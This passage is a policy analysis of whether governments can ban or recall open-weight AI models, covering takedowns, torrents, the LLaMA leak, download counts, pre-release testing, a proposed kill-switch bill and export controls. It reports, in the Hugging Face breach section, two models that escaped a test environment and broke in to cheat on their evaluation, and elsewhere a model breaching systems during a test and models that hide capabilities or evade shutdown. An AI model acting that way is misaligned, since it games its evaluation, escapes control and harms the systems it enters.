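
The simplest copy is a duplicate on the same site. Other Hugging Face users have already uploaded Kimi K3 to their own accounts. One copy holds the weights in 96 files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. An order that named only Moonshot's page would leave this copy online, but Hugging Face could find exact duplicates fairly easily by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes.

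Copies on other sites are harder to remove. Moonshot's model page also links to ModelScope, a Chinese repository with no obvious reason to obey an American order.

Peer-to-peer sharing doesn't need a repository. BitTorrent, a widely used system, cuts the file into small pieces and computes a hash for each. Anyone who wants the file obtains the list of hashes, often through a link short enough to paste into a chat. Their computer then collects the pieces from other people's computers and passes on the ones it has. It uses the hashes to reject altered pieces. If the police seize one computer, the file remains available as long as the others together hold every piece.

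Compressing a model changes its file hashes, so a search for exact duplicates will miss the compressed version. If a developer stores each weight in 16 bits, for example, a volunteer can round the weights to 4 bits each, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Kimi K3 has less room for compression than many models because its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which is already only about 4.5 bits each.

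Retrained, or fine-tuned, models are harder still to recognise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, companies routinely mix a Chinese model with their own data until its origin is unclear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

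Alibaba's Qwen models have a large number of derivatives, though counts vary. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that found 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day during the first seven months of 2026. Rai (2026), writing for Bloomberg, reports more than 300,000. At the daily rate in the Hugging Face report, an agency that banned Qwen and everything built on it would have about 1,400 new uploads to consider each week.

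A takedown from Hugging Face would still remove the official page, where most people would look first. Programs that fetch the model automatically from that address would stop working until somebody updated it. Some fine-tuned versions would also become useless to anyone who didn't already have the original weights, because their makers published only an adapter, a small file of changes that has to be combined with those weights. The takedown would not affect torrents, foreign repositories, complete fine-tuned versions that the order didn't name, or anything already on a private disk.

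How quickly all this happens depends on the size of the model. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that people share published weights "globally in minutes". That is true of small models. A 5-gigabyte file takes about seven minutes over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Kimi K3 takes

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 124,800 seconds,

or about 35 hours, and needs more disk space than many home computers have. A data centre with a connection a hundred times faster could fetch it in 21 minutes. For a model this large, the first copies therefore go mainly to companies, universities and a few well-equipped enthusiasts. An order issued on the first day might prevent many home copies, but it would be too late to prevent all the others.

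### The LLaMA leak

The best-known attempt to take back a model's weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. The company was trying to let outsiders study the models without giving them to everybody.

The arrangement lasted about a week. On Friday 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and several torrents were soon available. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Fortune (2023) cited a description of the leak as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta said it would continue its open research.

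Meta also tried to limit the spread with copyright notices. US law protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material when the copyright owner complains. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project containing a script for downloading LLaMA. Other users had made more than a hundred copies of the project, and Meta alleged that most or all of them infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

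A single letter to GitHub removed 403 projects, which shows how much a takedown can do where a firm controls the site. But it came 17 days after the link appeared on 4chan, and it removed a tool for fetching the weights. The torrents didn't depend on GitHub. In June, US senators Hawley (2023) and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta was changing its policies given the model's "unrestrained availability". Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general download the following month.

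The leak is strong evidence that a developer can't retrieve weights once strangers have them, but weaker evidence about what a government could do. Meta had only a copyright claim, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. No law made it a crime to possess LLaMA, and no agency ordered cloud companies to stop running it. Meta also had little reason to keep enforcing its claim once it had decided to give away the next version.

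Microsoft had a similar experience in April 2024, when its researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had downloaded the weights uploaded them again under their own accounts. In this case the copying was lawful because the researchers had released the model under a licence that let anyone pass it on, and withdrawing the model did not oblige anyone else to delete their copies.

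### Kimi K3 and what download counts measure

Kimi K3 is closer to the Microsoft case than to LLaMA. The day after the weights came out, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the model's licence lets developers around the world, including in the United States, use, copy, modify and distribute it. A government that wanted the copies removed could not rely on Moonshot's copyright and would need its own prohibition.

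By then the model had spread well beyond Moonshot. According to 李, K3 collected more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first half hour, the fastest start in the site's history. The cloud companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks said they had the model working on the first day. These companies would presumably obey an order to stop, but some person or program would still have to delete the files from their servers.

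Download figures for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, give a better idea of the scale than likes do. KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025) reported over 400,000 downloads of the main Kimi K2 model in a month. That is a lot for a model with a trillion parameters, which few people could run at home.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to March 2026, a figure the site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still using in August. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives a Chinese share of 44.2% among popular new models, a narrower category. Neither figure is enough to determine how much of the site a ban on Chinese models would affect, because Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads over the past four years to individuals and groups with no clear national base, and much of what they publish is compressed or adapted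 from other people's models. If a volunteer in Ohio compresses a Qwen model, for example, that version may not be counted in the Chinese total.

Some of the downloads that Hugging Face counts also transfer no weights. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site counts requests for a designated file, such as the configuration file, so that a model in 96 pieces doesn't register as 96 downloads. The count includes requests that only retrieve information about the file.

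The public counts also include repeat downloads by the same user, and AI World notes that people can download a model repeatedly to make it look popular. A company whose automated tests request a model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads in a 30-day month, although it is a single user. A host that downloads the model once and serves it to 100,000 customers would add one. Copies from torrents and ModelScope aren't counted. Rai's figure of more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months is therefore not a count of the people who downloaded them.

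Download counts don't show how many copies people have kept, which is their most serious gap on the question of recall. Many people who downloaded Kimi K2 have probably deleted it, if only to free disk space. Nobody knows how many still have it, so an agency that ordered everyone to delete a model could not tell whether 10% or 90% had complied.

The same figures give some support to the view that a ban can work. By Hugging Face's count, the 200 most popular models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Orders covering a few hundred pages could therefore disrupt a large share of ordinary traffic, though copies of the models would remain elsewhere.

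### Whether a ban moves use out of sight

If copies survive, a ban might not only fail but also move people from companies that keep records to places that nobody monitors. Gomes (2026) argues this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He expects that severe restrictions, without a supervised alternative, would lead people to use AI through informal channels, make countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies and send customers to providers outside Western regulation.

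Gomes supports the prediction with evidence from related areas. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

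Each of these facts shows that some people evade restrictions, but none shows how many. The smuggling case gives the value of the chips that got through one network, but not the value of the purchases that export controls prevented. An organisation counts towards Gartner's 69% even if it suspects only a handful of employees, so most staff may still obey the prohibition. The employees were also using public tools, which a government could block by acting against the provider. Programs for running models locally make hidden use possible, but many people use them where there is no ban, for privacy or to save money.

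More direct evidence of where customers might go comes from the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 and later reversed the decision. According to an essay in Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. These were sales pitches, and it is unclear how many customers switched. But the incident suggests that restrictions on hosted models can make open weights more attractive, because no government can switch them off remotely.

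Gomes also describes a milder outcome. If a government restricts open models but subsidises monitored cloud access, he expects a larger share of users to stay where auditing is feasible, while those set on avoiding oversight leave. A US ban limited to Chinese models would be closer to this than to his worst case, since Americans could still buy hosted access from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, or download an American open model. The worst case fits poorer countries better. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors that AI models need. Someone elsewhere who lost access to open weights would have to depend on a foreign provider or go without.

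In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented, and what it would imply for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The two questions are connected because a government that sees open weights as its way out of dependence on American companies has a reason to keep them available. If it allows a repository to operate on its territory, Americans can download from there too.

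Whether displacement makes a ban counterproductive also depends on how well companies watch their customers now. Suppose that 10,000 people use a model through American hosts, that 20 of them intend harm, and that the hosts catch 8 of those 20, so 12 succeed. After a ban, 9,000 users switch to approved models and the rest move to private machines or foreign hosts, where nobody catches anyone. If all 20 who intend harm are among those who move, the ban has cut use of the model by 90% but raised the number who succeed from 12 to 20. It reduces harm only if more than 8 of them give up. If the hosts had been catching nobody, the ban would help as soon as one gave up. These numbers are invented, and no government has published real ones.

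### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face itself became an example of a law-abiding user in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company needed to reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

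The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines. The model finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords and keys in the log left the company's systems. Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, reports that the attack was later traced to two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their evaluation.

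A strict ban on Chinese models would have made the victim's investigation harder without hindering the intruder, which ran on American models whose weights OpenAI had not published. Hugging Face is also the kind of user a ban can control. The signatories of the July letter, including Hugging Face, argue more generally that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers.

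But the case doesn't show that anyone must be able to download the weights. A hosted provider could check the identity of security teams in advance and give them a model with looser filters, although the teams would then have to send the provider the stolen credentials. An American open-weight model might also have worked. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A law that let companies keep an unapproved model for emergencies would remove much of the difficulty, but it would add another exemption to police.

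The letter's signatories also have commercial reasons for their position. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organised the letter, and that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many other signatories host them or sell software for using them. Their argument may still be right, but companies that earn money from open models are poor judges of how much the public would miss those models.

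### What the surviving copies are worth

MacCarthy responds most directly to the claim that only law-abiding people would obey a ban. He points out that opponents of gun control make the same argument, and governments ban guns anyway, with good results for public safety. Governments also prohibit copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people ignore the law. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else on the dark web.

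Guns are a poor comparison because, unlike model weights, they can't be copied. Copyrighted films are a better one, and people still share them after decades of enforcement. MacCarthy also overstates his case when he writes that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on a big company's cloud. LLaMA spread by torrent, and many models are small enough to run on a personal computer. His claim is more plausible for a model like K3, which needs expensive hardware that most people would have to rent.

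He is probably also right about ordinary users. Most want something that works without much effort, with somebody to call when it breaks. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the services around them. If so, a government can block much of what customers depend on. People can reach the hosted Chinese services through a virtual private network that hides their location, but even these become less convenient when the app is missing from stores and American payment cards don't work. Tom's Hardware describes both restrictions as effective. Some people give up when a task takes twenty minutes instead of one.

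Surviving copies also lose their appeal as better models appear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a page listing the K2 models on Hugging Face, showed 96,300 downloads for the original model and 220,000 for the newer K2 Thinking. The original had once drawn over 400,000 in a month. K3 may be going the same way. Hermes (2026), in *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*, an AI-written blog post, reports that Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 100 days after those of K3. The ageing of old copies would help enforcement only if a government could stop later releases from reaching its citizens, so that those who kept the old file fell further behind each year. Otherwise they would download the new one.

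Falling behind matters a good deal to a software company whose competitors have better tools, but much less to someone with a single harmful purpose. MacCarthy recounts how Andrew Yoon, the research director of the nonprofit CivAI, told a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. If its instructions were good enough to work, they will be just as good in five years, whatever newer models can do by then. A takedown order could not make the old copy less dangerous, though better vaccines or closer control of laboratory supplies could.

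No government has yet banned a popular open-weight model for everybody and measured its use before and after. The evidence that copies survive is very strong, since both Meta and Microsoft lost control of their models within days. The evidence that a ban would reduce ordinary use is indirect but fairly good, because so many people rely on hosts, stores and a few well-known pages. The evidence is weakest for the people a safety ban is mainly meant to stop. Neither side knows how many of them would give up if the easy download disappeared, and this cannot be worked out from download counts.

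## The view that control must come before release

Nobody can take back published weights, so several writers on AI policy conclude that governments should act while only the developer has the weights, by testing the model, requiring a licence to release it, or refusing permission.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work for open models, but only at the right chokepoints. He begins with the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

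The order rested on a disputed reading of export law, and it cut off many Americans along with foreigners. But it shows how much a government can do while one company holds the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same order would have shut down its own service but left every other copy running.

### Why the timing matters

On 5 August 2026, 27 days after opening Muse Spark 1.1 to the public, Meta disclosed that the model had breached another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. The model got onto the internet because the testing company, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly, and it then altered those systems. Meta hosts Muse Spark 1.1, so it could still change the model or turn it off. But Meta also planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If a fault in that version was discovered 27 days after release, Meta could do little more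 than warn people. MacCarthy, who describes the case, sees no sense in testing 1.2 less strictly than 1.1 just because Meta has decided to publish its weights.

The difference in possible harm can be large. Say that a new model has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous ability that its developer missed, and that criminals who found it would cause $100 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and fixes it after two months, the expected damage is

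0.05 × 2 × $100 million = $10 million.

If the developer has published the weights, and the copies stay useful to criminals for three years, the expected damage is

0.05 × 36 × $100 million = $180 million.

A test that catches half of these faults before release would prevent $5 million of damage from the hosted model and $90 million from the open one. These numbers are invented, and real damage would probably fall as potential victims improved their defences. Blocking harmless models by mistake would also offset some of the test's benefit. But testing before release is worth more for an open model if its copies stay dangerous for longer than a host would take to react.

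Regulators also get some warning of what to test for. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models of any kind (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). If a closed model can break into company networks by itself, officials can expect an open model to do the same within a year. They may have less time, because the institute tested open models from April, and Kimi K3 appears to be a significant advance on them.

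A test before release has to allow for what users will do afterwards. Uren notes that users can quickly remove an open model's safeguards, so a model that refuses an examiner's dangerous questions may answer them a day after release. Some people conclude that testing open models is pointless. MacCarthy replies that users can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave safeguards out. His reply is only partly convincing, because fine-tuning a closed model normally happens on the provider's machines, where the provider can refuse or stop it. It would be better for examiners to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, which means that a model might fail as a download even if it would pass as a hosted service.

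### Anthropic's proposal and its critics

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a system of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously favoured laws that only made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and he bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

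Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment. It could act only on those four grounds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

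Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. The FAA can ground an aircraft already in service, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so government control over open models would depend almost entirely on blocking them beforehand.

The computing threshold may also miss some dangerous models, because a developer could distil a very capable model and stay below it. Anthropic itself points out that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In a statement the following month, Anthropic called for tests of all "sufficiently capable" models, which would close this gap if regulators could measure capability before deciding which models to test.

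OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Amodei's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment. It also finds that most of what the plan needs does not yet exist, including threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessing. Anthropic's proposal depends on much the same things. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said it went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

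#### The July statement on open weights

In its July statement, Anthropic applied the proposal to open-weight models. It rejected a ban on all such models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Startups and universities with less capable models would be exempt from testing. For other models, Anthropic left open whether publishing the weights makes a model more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. It wanted tests to settle both questions, and it cited research with the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

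The statement disputed the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example was biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with easily obtained materials, while a defence such as mass vaccination takes years even if all goes well. This is a serious reason to test models before release, although its strength depends on how much a model adds to what a skilled biologist can already do, which a test would have to measure.

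PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* dates the statement to 27 July, three days after the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to decline to sign, leaving it alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI still depend on.

Critics suspect that the proposal serves Anthropic's interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that one of them, Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining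 Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but doubts that restrictions would keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest, but its proposal would also cover its own models, and a company's motives don't show whether a test is needed. The critics' better argument is about how such a test would work. If examiners strip the safeguards and fail every model that can then do something dangerous, every open model above a certain level of ability may fail. The developer of a hosted model could still pass by adding filters and monitoring. A rule written to treat open and closed models alike could therefore ban the most capable open ones in practice. Whether it does depends on how much danger the government will accept and whether developers find safeguards that users can't remove.

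An essay in Just Security suggests a milder rule, under which developers would assess each model's risks in light of existing capabilities and how they plan to release it. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one achieves little. But developers would be judging models they want to release, and a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a large increase in risk.

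### The White House framework

The Trump administration adopted a weaker form of review in August 2026. Its framework is formally voluntary, so the government examines a closed model before release only if the company chooses to submit it. The examination takes place on agreed security terms, and CEPA's *AI Confusion* says that laboratories give the authorities access 30 days before release.

American companies may not feel free to refuse. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the government imposed export controls even though Anthropic had given it an early look at its new model and helped it reduce the risks. This was the first time the United States had used such controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because a company that declines has to wonder whether it will be the next to face controls.

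Open models are largely outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. MacCarthy understands it to exclude American open models too, such as those from Meta and the startup Reflection AI. Because the disclaimer covers only the period after release, officials might still be able to ask Meta for an early look at Muse Spark 1.2. The White House does not plan to publish the text, so nobody outside the government can check this.

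If control has to come before release, the framework focuses on the wrong models, because it provides for examining models that a developer could still withdraw but not those that nobody can. The administration apparently had other priorities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that it seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Moran, proposed a bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI to report incidents and build the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models. It would generally cover models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as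 OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to order a shutdown after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary. Possible triggers include a model that hides its capabilities or evades a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A company that disobeys could owe up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the bottom of the bill's range would owe the equivalent of a year's AI revenue after 25 days.

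The bill fits the case that prompted it quite well, because OpenAI ran the two models itself and could have obeyed an order to stop them. The developer of an open model could not stop copies running in other people's data centres. It could build a switch into the software that comes with the weights, but users could run the weights with other software.

The duty to build a shutdown mechanism is therefore awkward for a company such as Meta. If the duty covers every copy of a model, a company that publishes the weights cannot comply, so the bill would in effect stop the largest American developers from openly releasing their most expensive models. If it covers only the copies that a company runs itself, it leaves out those that are hardest to stop. Congress would have to specify which copies the duty covers.

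When Politico described the bill, its sponsors were about to introduce it and two advocacy groups had endorsed it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The idea worries America's allies. The day before the bill appeared, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

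### Developers outside the regulator's reach

The most serious difficulty for this view is that the developer may be in another country. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and a Chinese developer such as Moonshot needs no American permission to publish one. A source familiar with the White House framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." The United States can test Chinese models once they are out, but by then it is too late to stop the release. Just Security (2026) counts five reports on Chinese models by the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, since January 2025.

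MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, wherever it comes from. A foreign developer would then have a reason to submit to tests if it wanted American customers enough. One that didn't could still publish its weights on a Chinese site.

Anthropic would also act earlier, by keeping powerful chips out of China to make it harder for developers beyond the reach of US law to train dangerous models. Tighter controls on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, may well slow these developers down, but they could also give them more reason to publish their models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China cannot accumulate hardware as fast as the United States, so it releases its models and lets developers around the world improve them.

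MacCarthy's and Anthropic's positions both depend on cooperation with Beijing. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. It thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China as well. MacCarthy notes that the two countries' police forces already work together against child sexual abuse networks and online scams. Washington and Beijing have agreed to start discussions on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), but this falls far short of a shared test that can block a release.

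Beijing may also want the releases to continue. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China distributes open weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology, with support from state policy and capital. The committee compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it, because it was cheap and it worked.

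### China's draft export controls

China's government is the one body that could reliably stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, and that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and were to issue a final version afterwards. In the meantime exporters have to register. A consultant quoted by China Money Network stresses that most export controls are not export bans.

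荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Southern Window, gives the thresholds for large models. The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the draft's parameter threshold, as do Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but is covered because of its ranking. However, the draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. By 荣's reading, this exempts Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, while ERNIE 5.0 remains controlled because it is closed.

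New weights are not "already" in the public domain before a developer publishes them, so the exemption may not cover the act of publishing them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which would hardly be necessary if every future release were exempt. If Beijing requires a licence for new open releases, it will have the control before publication that Washington lacks, even if it approves every application at first.

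The draft seems mainly intended to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. 荣 traces it partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing forbade the sale in April 2026. The controls cover transfers of ownership, licences to use intellectual property abroad, and the installation of unpublished models on foreign servers. But some items concern misuse. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

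The draft is mixed evidence of whether a developer's own state will act. Beijing is clearly willing to stop a Chinese company from selling its technology to a foreign buyer, but it has not yet stopped one from giving a model away, though it has discussed doing so. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) in July to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release.

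Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not decided whether to crack down. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for open source and, in the same list of priorities, for keeping AI secure and controllable. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) expects Beijing to use the popularity of its open models for as long as it can, perhaps with stronger controls on their release and distribution. Uren is more confident that releases of powerful open models are coming to an end, because he doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate models that anyone can use for hacking. A large attack on a Chinese target with a Chinese open model would probably persuade Beijing to restrict such models sooner than anything Washington could offer.

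### What a closing would mean for other countries

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. Many governments have planned on that support. In April, CNAS (2026) had found that countries increasingly saw open models as the most practical way to avoid dependence on a single supplier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to combine reliable access to foreign models with some capacity of their own in case that access fails. One way to gain such capacity is to modify a foreign open model. Rio de Janeiro, for example, has published a model built on Qwen, as an essay in Lawfare describes.

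If the releases stopped, Rio could keep using and retraining the models it has, but it would get no better Qwen to build on. Open models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and would be 16 to 19 months behind after a year if nobody else released better ones. That may not matter much for answering residents' questions about rubbish collection, but it would matter for defending the city's computers against attackers with newer models.

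The Chinese draft would still allow hosted access, since it does not cover websites, apps or programming interfaces. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could still send its questions to ERNIE 5.0 in China, but Baidu would need a licence to install the model on the bank's own servers. The draft would thus push foreign customers towards access that a supplier can cut off. American hosted models carry the same risk, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June. A country that wanted to depend on neither Chinese nor American suppliers would need an open model from somewhere else. Sharma's account of China's strategy suggests that few countries have one because the Chinese weights were free, which left little reason to pay for an alternative.

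## What export-control law reaches

Export controls were designed for goods that cross borders, such as machine tools, aircraft parts and computer chips, and they fit AI models badly. A customer in Paris can use an American model while its weights stay in a data centre in Virginia, and a developer can send the weights to every country at once by posting them on a website. US export law is weakest when weights are posted publicly, although the government then loses control of them for good. In June 2026 officials stretched the law to cover remote use.

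### How the rules work

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military or similar uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A core part of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, which sorts items into coded categories (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). Advanced AI chips, for example, fall into category 3A090. An exporter looks up the item's category and destination, and applies to BIS for a licence if the rules require one.

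An American item that isn't on the list can still need a licence, depending on who will receive it and what they will do with it. An ordinary office computer may need no licence for a school in Jakarta but need one for a Russian military intelligence agency.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which covers emailing a file to Berlin as well as shipping a crate there. The definition also covers some transfers within the country. If a company in Texas releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rules, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so a colleague with a green card could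 read the same code without a licence.

A deemed export requires a "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when somebody passes it on in speech or writing. In June 2026, the main legal question became whether a chatbot's customer receives a release.

BIS normally changes the rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, which takes months. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes a much faster tool called an "is informed" letter. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

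### Why publishing weights takes them out of the rules

The EAR do not apply to published technology or software. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an item is published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting it in an open library or posting it on a public website is enough. The developer then needs no licence and has no duty under these rules to find out who downloads it.

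An American developer that emails unpublished weights to one laboratory in Shanghai may therefore need a licence, while a developer that posts them for everyone, including that laboratory, does not. This looks absurd as a way to keep a model out of Chinese hands, but the exclusion for published material protects free access to information, which is why *Harvard Law Review* connects it with the First Amendment. It also has a practical basis, because refusing a licence to a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from a library.

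Some releases are harder to classify. Meta's original LLaMA release in 2023 would probably not have qualified as "published", because Meta approved each researcher who received the weights. It is unclear whether the leak changed that, since the regulation doesn't specify who has to make an item public. Kimi K3 seems more straightforward because its licence lets people copy the file and pass it on, although large hosts must sign a separate agreement before they sell access.

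The exclusion applies only once the weights are public. If BIS sent Meta an "is informed" letter the day before a planned release, Meta would presumably need a licence to send the unpublished weights abroad. A letter sent after the release would come too late because the exclusion would already apply.

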